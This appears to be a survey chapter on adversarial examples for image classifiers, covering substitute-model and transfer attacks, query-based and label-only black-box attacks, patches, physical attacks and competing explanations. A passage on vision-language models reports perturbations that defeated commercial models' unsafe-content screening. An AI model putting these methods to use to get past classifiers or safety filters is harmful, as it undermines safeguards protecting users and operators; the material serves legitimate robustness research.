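A model that stands in for the target is called a surrogate or substitute. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained one by querying the target. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks automatically, and got a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They never saw its design or weights, and it returned only labels. The attack had four steps:

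1. Collect a small set of digit images and get the target's label for each.
2. Train a substitute network on those labels.
3. For each image, compute how the substitute's output for that label responds to each pixel, and shift every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of the response.
4. Add the shifted images to the set, get the target's labels for them, and train the substitute again.

The third step uses the same signed gradients as FGSM, but to select training images where the model's output changes quickly. Substitutes trained on images made by adding random noise failed to learn. The set doubles each round, so 100 images grow to 6,400 in six rounds.

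A substitute that started from 150 MNIST test digits reached only 81.2% accuracy, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples the team made on it with a budget of 0.3. To rule out any help from MNIST itself, the team also trained a substitute starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. That substitute was 67% accurate, and 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled the target.

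These success rates depend heavily on the perturbation budget, ε. In a similar test on a local network, 22% of the examples transferred at ε = 0.25 and 85% at ε = 0.5.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that the substitute's design matters little, though their figures show some effect. Across nine designs, between 43% and 76% of the examples transferred at ε = 0.4, and the design copied from the target did best. The substitute and target can also be different types of model. The team used logistic regression, a simple linear method, as the substitute and fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google with 96.19% and 88.94% of their examples. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as substitutes for every type of model it studied except decision trees.

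### Several surrogates and momentum

An attacker who already has models trained for a similar task can attack without querying the target. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used five networks trained on ImageNet, along with 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the others. Untargeted examples transferred well, leaving the other networks with an accuracy of 5% to 39%. Targeted examples made another network give the chosen wrong label in at most 4% of cases.

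The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness levels out of 255. A budget of 8/255 would cap this figure at 8. Examples with a change of less than 2 levels fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly.

Liu and colleagues then optimised each perturbation against four networks at once and tested it on the fifth. The fifth network now gave the chosen wrong label for 11% to 46% of the targeted examples, although the average change had grown to about 30 levels. Untargeted examples, with an average change of about 17 levels, cut its accuracy to 6% or less. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network has little effect on the other three, so the optimisation favours changes that work on all four. Such changes are more likely to work on a fifth network because networks trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

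The team also sent targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service with its own training data and labels. Of the examples made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the picture, and 18% received labels close in meaning to the target. For those made on a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the matches by eye.

Repeated signed steps beat FGSM when the attacker has the weights, but the resulting examples can transfer worse to other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, made untargeted examples on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on Inception v4. FGSM fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2% of the time. Ten smaller steps fooled Inception v3 every time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting,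 because the extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the first model that the second does not share.

Their remedy is to keep a running total g of the gradients and follow its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁).

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, ‖∇L‖₁, stops a single large gradient from dominating the total. The constant μ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step, and μ = 1 worked best. Suppose the scaled gradient entries for one pixel value are 3, 2 and −1 in three successive steps. The ordinary method moves the value up twice and then down. With momentum and μ = 1, the totals are 3, 5 and 4, so the value goes up each time. The brief reversal, which may reflect only a local quirk of the surrogate, does not change the direction.

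Momentum raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled the surrogate every time. Dong and colleagues raised success rates further by using momentum to attack the average of three networks' raw class scores. The resulting images fooled a fourth network 69.6% to 87.9% of the time. Against adversarially trained networks, the attack succeeded on only 23% to 40% of images, even with six surrogates.

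### Estimating gradients from scores

If the target returns scores, an attacker can measure the gradient. Raising one pixel value by a small amount h, then lowering it by h, and comparing the two losses gives

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is an image with a 1 at value i and zeros elsewhere. This is a finite difference. It takes two queries per value, so a single gradient of a 224-by-224 colour photograph takes 301,056 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

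Attackers can save queries by changing all the values at once in a random direction and averaging the results over many directions. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues write in *Square Attack* (2019) that even this takes many queries on large images, so later methods restrict the search to fewer dimensions, for example by changing whole blocks of pixels together. In their tests on three ImageNet networks, one such method, Bandits, needed between 394 and 957 queries on average.

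Square Attack uses no gradients. It starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly shifting each colour channel in each stripe up or down by the full budget, ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets each colour channel inside it to either +ε or −ε from the original. It keeps the change only if the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class shrinks. The squares start at about 5% of the picture, or 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph, and get smaller as the search continues.

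Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05, about 13 brightness levels, and a limit of 10,000 queries. Any wrong label counted as a success.

| Network | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 query for VGG-16 means that the opening stripes alone often fooled the model. For the later changes, scattering the same number of pixels at random instead of grouping them in a square raised the average for ResNet-50 from 73 queries to 339. These networks apply filters to small square windows of the picture, and a square patch completely fills more of those windows than any other shape of the same area.

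Square Attack does not use gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding them. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against L∞ perturbations, and its gradients are unreliable for L2 attacks. With an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random starts reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason.

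### Using only the label

Many services return only the predicted label. A small change to the picture usually leaves that label unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing from most queries near the original. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack therefore starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies, such as the original mixed with heavy noise. For a targeted attack, it starts from a picture of the target class. The attacker proposes random steps that bring this picture closer to the original and keeps each one that leaves the label wrong. The picture moves along the boundary of the correct class and gradually comes to resemble the original.

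Boundary Attack throws away the steps that fail. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those answers as well. Each round of their method has three parts:

1. Find a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between the misclassified picture and the original.
2. Query many tiny random changes around that point. Add up the changes that keep the label wrong, subtract the others, and use the result as an estimate of the gradient's direction.
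3. Take a step in that direction, halving it until the label is wrong, and return to the first part.

The first round uses about 100 random changes, and later rounds use more. For attacks on ResNets, the table gives the median L2 distance from the original image after a given number of queries.

| Test | Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
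| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump brought the changes to half of the CIFAR-10 pictures close to the standard L2 budget of 0.5 after 1,000 queries and well within it after 5,000. On ImageNet, an L2 distance of 0.84 is a change of roughly half a brightness level per pixel value. Making the model output a chosen label is much harder. After 20,000 queries, the typical change was still about seven levels per pixel value.

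### What limits on queries prevent

If a service withholds its scores, an attack needs thousands of queries instead of tens or hundreds. A limit on the number of requests then slows the attacker. Chen and colleagues report that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, 20,000 queries for one picture take about 11 minutes, so the limit hardly matters to someone altering a single picture, though it is a serious obstacle to altering a million.

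A service can also look for long runs of nearly identical pictures. Chen and colleagues expect this would filter out the less efficient attacks. But if the service returns scores, a cap on queries has to be very low to work, because half of the successful Square Attacks on ResNet-50 needed 11 queries or fewer.

Substitute models weaken query limits further, because the attacker queries the target only to train the substitute and can then alter any number of pictures without querying the target again. Liu and colleagues sent no queries to Clarifai before submitting the final pictures, and query limits give no protection against this kind of transfer.

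### One perturbation for many pictures

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the model on most pictures. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s had one, since the same pattern was the best attack on every 3. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such patterns for deep networks. Their method goes through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the model on a photograph, the method adds the smallest change that does and then brings the pattern back within the budget.

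With a budget of 10 brightness levels, the universal patterns changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on which of six ImageNet networks classified them. The patterns also transfer between networks, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this only for untargeted attacks, as Liu and colleagues point out. An attacker who has computed a universal pattern only has to add it to each picture. Universal sounds can fool speech recognisers in a similar way.

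An adversarial patch is also reusable, but it is plainly visible. The attacker can change one small region of the picture by any amount but cannot alter the rest. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues optimised a round sticker over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles at once, so that it would work wherever it was placed. When they put a printed copy on a table next to a banana, an image classifier labelled the scene a toaster, although a person would still see a banana and an odd sticker. Norm-based budgets do not describe this threat well, because the sticker changes a small number of pixels by large amounts.

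### Printed and physical objects

Papernot and colleagues altered an image of a stop sign so that a classifier labeled it a yield sign. They noted that an attacker would have to change the real sign, for example with stickers or paint, to use this against a car. The car's camera captures the sign from varying distances and angles, in changing light, and with some blur. Any of these variations may stop a perturbation tuned to exact pixel values from working.

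Expectation over transformation deals with the problem by including these changes in the optimisation. The attacker chooses a range of transformations t, such as rotations, distances and lighting conditions, and looks for an object x′ that maximises the average

E[log P(target label | t(x′))]

over random draws of t, while keeping the change to the object's appearance small. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of transformations, computes a gradient through each one, and follows the average. Evaluators use the same averaging to test classifiers that contain randomness. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, for example, average over 20 random runs of their image model when they attack it.

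Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and used it on a 3D-printed turtle. They had the weights of the classifier, Inception v3, and changed only the colouring of the shell and skin. They photographed the turtle 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less successful, with 59 photographs labelled espresso and 10 labelled correctly.

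The best-known experiment on road signs is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45-mph speed limit. This worked in every photograph taken from a standstill, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and several angles, and in 84.8% of the video frames they tested from a moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves, so they knew its weights, and they cropped each frame to the sign before classifying it. A self-driving car, by contrast, must first find the sign in the scene, and it can combine many frames before acting.

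Lu, Sibai and colleagues made that objection in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Their altered stop signs fooled a detector only at certain distances and angles, and the detector still recognised the signs in most pictures. The result shows how quickly an attack's success can fall when conditions change, but it does not refute the later attacks, because they had not optimised their signs over viewpoints. Expectation over transformation widens the range of conditions in which an attack works, but it does not guarantee success outside the range the attacker sampled, and a wider range usually requires a more visible change.

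### Transfer to large vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The weights of the leading commercial models are private. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that simple transfer attacks work less well on these models than on open ones, because the commercial models differ more from any surrogate. Its tests on commercial models therefore combined several surrogates with random variations of the input.

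Stronger transfer methods have since raised the success rates. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, without querying them while making the perturbations. Their surrogates were three versions of CLIP, an open network that matches pictures with captions. They altered each picture so that the surrogates' internal representation of it resembled that of an unrelated target picture. They compared the representations at several late layers, whereas earlier attacks used only the final layer, and they penalised perturbations that worked on some surrogates but not others.

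The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average with a budget of 16/255, and between 62% and 86% of the time on individual models. Six earlier methods averaged between 0.6% and 65.5%. On the six models that Nie and colleagues also tested at smaller budgets, success fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255, which is still twice the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255.

"Success" has a looser meaning here than for a classifier. The attacked model described both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scored how similar the two descriptions were, with a score above 0.5 counting as a success. The weakest method succeeded only 0.6% of the time, which suggests that unrelated pictures rarely pass this test by chance. In a second experiment, which did not rely on similarity scores, six commercial models answered questions about the original pictures, and their average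 accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1% under attack.

Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high reasoning. The perturbations also weakened content screening. When Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 whether pictures contained particular kinds of unsafe content, it detected 76.3% of the unaltered unsafe pictures and 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, detection fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

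Adversarial training can reduce transfer, at least between open models. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) trained the image-reading part of two such models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, on adversarial examples. The models became more resistant to examples transferred between them. The perturbation budget was 4/255, a quarter of that in Nie and colleagues' main test.

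## Why small perturbations change the answer

An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why random noise of the same strength does little harm, and why a perturbation made for one network often fools another trained separately. Researchers have looked for the cause in the arithmetic of high-dimensional inputs, the training data, the shape of the region a network assigns to each class, and the way a network stores information. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that researchers have reached no consensus.

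### Linearity in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small perturbations change the answer because deep networks are too linear. Thousands of tiny changes that all push a linear score the same way add up to a large change, and deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Researchers had earlier attributed the problem to the networks' extreme nonlinearity, or to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training sample.

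As a digit moved further in the FGSM direction, the raw class scores of a deep network changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples sat in small isolated pockets, the label would have switched back and forth. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters more than its exact end point, and a second network whose gradient points roughly the same way will probably fail too.

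Different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because the networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. They made adversarial digits using a deep maxout network and tested them on a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network, which gives confident answers only near a stored reference point. Among digits that the maxout network and the softmax classifier both got wrong, the two gave the same label 84.6% of the time. The equivalent figure for the RBF network was 54.3%. The softmax classifier's higher agreement supports the linear explanation, but even the very nonlinear RBF network matched the maxout network's errors much more often than the 11% expected from choosing randomly among the nine wrong labels.

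In the same experiments, an attack on a group of twelve networks caused an error rate of 91.1%, even though their outputs were averaged. Averaging should cancel the quirks of individual networks, so this result counts against the idea that such quirks explain the errors.

High dimension alone does not make a linear classifier vulnerable. If we replace each pixel with four identical copies and give every copy the original weight, the largest change an attacker can make to the weighted sum quadruples, but so does the sum itself, so the attacker needs the same ε as before. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) called the formal argument that linearity causes adversarial examples unconvincing and described classes of images on which linear models have none. They also noted that the altered 3s and 7s that fool a linear model look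 very different from the altered photographs that fool GoogLeNet.

Their alternative explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A class boundary that crosses this sheet at a shallow angle separates the classes correctly but lies close to the images on both sides. When training uses very little regularisation, the usual way to limit overfitting, the boundary tilts to fit the training data and strong adversarial examples appear.

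Salvatore and colleagues add that linearity does not easily explain why many small steps work better than a single large one. The advantage of small steps shows that curvature matters, but a single step still causes much of the loss in accuracy, as FGSM did on Mądry and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

### Patterns that predict but break easily

A tilted boundary can be an accident of the training sample, but it can also be the most accurate way to classify. For example, a classifier might tell dogs from cats by two independent measurements, one large and one small. The large measurement averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and alone it identifies 84% of the animals correctly. The small measurement averages +0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. It identifies 92% correctly because it varies less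 within each class relative to the gap between the two averages.

The most accurate classifier gives the small signal about 200 times as much weight as the large one and gets 96% right. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.02, its accuracy drops to 28%. A classifier that uses only the large signal stays at 84%.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image collections are full of patterns like the small signal. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

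E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A feature that is useful but fails this second test is a non-robust feature. The attack changes the small signal's score from +0.82 to −0.82. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features. This explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained for the same task tend to learn the same non-robust features.

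To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Pick a target class for each training picture and add a small perturbation that makes the network output that class.
3. Relabel the picture with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled pictures only, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

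The targets were picked either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns each class one other class as its target. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

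The fixed rule is the more demanding test. If it relabels every dog as "cat", a network that learned from the visible animal would label every dog in the test set "cat" and score close to zero. The new network was never trained on a recognisable cat labelled "cat", yet it classified 43.7% of real pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. Perturbations that only exploited faults peculiar to the first network would have taught the new one nothing about real pictures.

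The team also ran the experiment in reverse. For each training picture, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until it produced the same activations as the training picture in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. This kept the features that the robust network used and made other features useless for predicting the label. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a network with considerable robustness. When the team built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

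### Challenges to the relabelling experiment

Visible features might have leaked into the perturbations. Goh (2019) checked this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on provably robust features alone. With the random-target set as training data, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so robust features account for some of the accuracy of models trained on that set. With the fixed-rule set, it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-rule result.

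Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these pictures with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. The wrong labels carried information about the first network, much as in distillation. For instance, if the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the new network can learn from that label to associate green backgrounds with frogs.

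This weakens the random-target result as evidence about perturbations. The fixed-rule labels, however, depend only on the original class, so they carry no information about the first network. Whatever the new network learned about the correct classes must therefore have come through the perturbations.

The most informative challenge is Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran made perturbations that raised the probability of the target class on one network while ten separately trained networks still gave the correct label. These perturbations fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a new network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for ordinary PGD. In a repeat of the fixed-rule experiment, a new network trained on them learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels and learned almost nothing about the correct classes. Its accuracy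 on real pictures was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD perturbations.

Nakkiran built a task with no intrinsically fragile patterns. The pictures were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand shifts of up to 0.9. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a shift of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

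Adversarial examples therefore have at least two sources. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only source. They also argued that the link between transfer and shared features is stronger if perturbations that don't transfer also give a new network nothing useful to learn. Their own experiment supports this link. They trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set, and the designs that learned most from it were also the most easily fooled by examples transferred from the original network.

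### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues look at all the images a network would accept as members of a class, including images that no camera would ever produce. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold and define it as every image to which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random static and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples spread in, using the participation ratio

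d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. Equal variance in three directions and none elsewhere gives d = 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy had a d of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class had a d of about 10. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, had a ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and the ratio was as high for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

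The samples look like static to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar in 2014, when a digit classifier confidently classified 98.35% of pure-noise images as digits.

A region that spreads in nearly every direction should pass close to any picture. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is

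(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's root-mean-square radius. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the radius counts. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the first term is 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060.

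In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3, so the model explains the trend but not why adversarial perturbations are as small as they are.

The team tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. The search also had to move further from random static to reach their class regions, with the squared distance rising from close to zero for networks with the highest ratios to about 600 for those with the lowest. A set of ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

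This correlation does not establish whether a smaller region makes a network robust. Adversarial training could both shrink the region and make the network robust, and none of the networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. The two measurements also overlap. If a class region lies close to random static, the search stops near its starting point, and the samples still spread in every direction because static does. In that case, a high ratio and a short distance may largely reflect the same property.

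The ratio describes how evenly the samples spread, rather than the literal dimension of a class region. Every such region has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can become considerably more robust while its class regions remain far more spread out than real photographs. A direct test would shrink the regions by some means other than adversarial training and then attack the network.

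### Superposition

Other researchers look for the cause in a network's internal representations. They define a feature as a concept or pattern that the network represents as a direction in its activations, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. Networks can store more features than that by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few features are present in any one input.

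The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, then the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

With 100 directions in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap vᵢ·vⱼ is at least 0.2 in size. One other active feature changes the reading of feature j by about 0.2, which the network can suppress with a threshold. An attacker who shifts each of the other 99 features by 0.05, up or down according to the sign of its overlap, changes the reading by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99, almost as much as if feature j were fully present. This is the same sum as in the linear explanation, with overlaps in place of weights.

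*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this on toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These models pack in more features when the features are rarer in the data. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and ordinary models had about twice as much interference as adversarially trained ones.

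Gorton and Lewis could vary only the robustness of ResNet18, an image classifier, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition. The measure is indirect, though, because activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did, while FGSM examples activated hardly any more than clean images.

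Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy task that makes the mechanism easier to check. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, so the class directions overlap. These overlaps predict the best perturbation, and PGD found almost the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match).

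With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because the network can then represent the true rule exactly and there are no errors to find.

The toy task also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks arranged their features differently from one training run to the next, and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement every time.

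The link between superposition and adversarial examples is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer and attacked the network. They checked whether the attacks' effects on classes not involved in the attack followed the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer, but that network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the wider network, so overlap between its class directions explains little of its vulnerability. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

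In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model with 30 strong features, scaled by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested.

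The design makes this outcome likely because the attack budget, a tenth of the average input length, is roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack can therefore erase or reverse any weak feature. The result shows that the proposed chain of causes can occur, but not that it occurs in image classifiers.

### Evidence from single neurons

In superposition, features share directions, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts instead of the single concept it could otherwise represent. Gorton and Lewis expect adversarially trained networks to have less superposition. This fits the earlier findings they cite, in which neurons in such networks matched concepts people understand.

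The superposition account can hold even if each neuron responds mainly to one feature. It would be undercut if every feature had its own neuron, because the feature directions would then be perpendicular and would not interfere. But a neuron that responds mainly to one feature can still respond slightly to many others, and an attack works by adding up slight responses. Overlap also remains where a layer has too few dimensions for the outputs computed from it. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, so its class directions cannot all be perpendicular.

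A single neuron can also represent two opposite features, one with positive activations and the other with negative ones. This form of superposition resembles the arrangement at which vulnerability dipped in Gorton and Lewis's toy models. Finding neurons with one main function would be a reason to doubt that interference is severe everywhere, but only attacks on networks with measured interference can show how much it contributes to adversarial examples.

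### Compatible explanations and separating tests

Most of these explanations can be true together. Non-robust features are a property of the data, superposition is a way networks store features, and near-linearity lets small effects add up in either case. The explanations differ on which cause matters most, and each predicts that a different change would make networks more robust.

| Proposed cause | Change that should help | Evidence so far |
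|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Units that respond only near familiar inputs | An RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2% |
| Overfitting | Stopping training earlier, or cleaner labels | Stopping early worked on the black and white squares |
| Non-robust features | Removing them from the training pictures | Ordinary training on filtered pictures gave considerable robustness |
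| Widely spread class regions | Shrinking the regions directly | Only a correlation across existing networks |
| Superposition | More dimensions for the same features | Worked in toy models, with a weaker link in image classifiers |

Non-robust features and superposition can each cause vulnerability alone. The dog-and-cat classifier has two signals and a separate weight for each, so nothing is in superposition. A shift of 0.02 still makes it misclassify. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, the evidence for each class is reliable, and the errors come from compression.

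The two accounts lead to different predictions for a network with enough room for every feature. If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, the network should stay vulnerable as long as it uses them. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that the same feature can be robust or brittle, depending on whether its direction interferes with the directions that decide the class.

High transfer, where adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, suggests that the networks share a cause of failure. Shared non-robust features could explain this, as could similar arrangements of features in superposition. Overfitting to random label errors gives no obvious reason for two networks to fail in the same way. Transfer alone does not show whether the shared cause lies in the data or in how networks store features.

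### Comparison with human vision

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon because people decide which changes to a picture should not matter. A faint pattern that predicts "cat" is as valid a feature for classification as an ear.

Small perturbations can also fool people who see an image only briefly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues created perturbed images and gave people limited time to view them. Viewers often classified one altered picture of a cat as a dog. The experiment does not show that such images would fool someone who could look for longer.

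If ordinary networks fail because they use patterns that people ignore, adversarial training might make them classify more as people do. Some evidence supports this. When Salvatore and colleagues sampled the class regions of their most robust networks, a few samples looked recognisably like a deer, dog or horse. These samples came from classes with participation ratios of 80 to 140 in one network and 289 and 307 in another, far below the roughly 3,060 of an ordinary network. In 2020, Golan and colleagues made images that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently, and people tended to choose the robust network's label.

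In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet classifiers made robust by adversarial training at a budget of 4/255. They searched the output of an image generator for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently put in different classes. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

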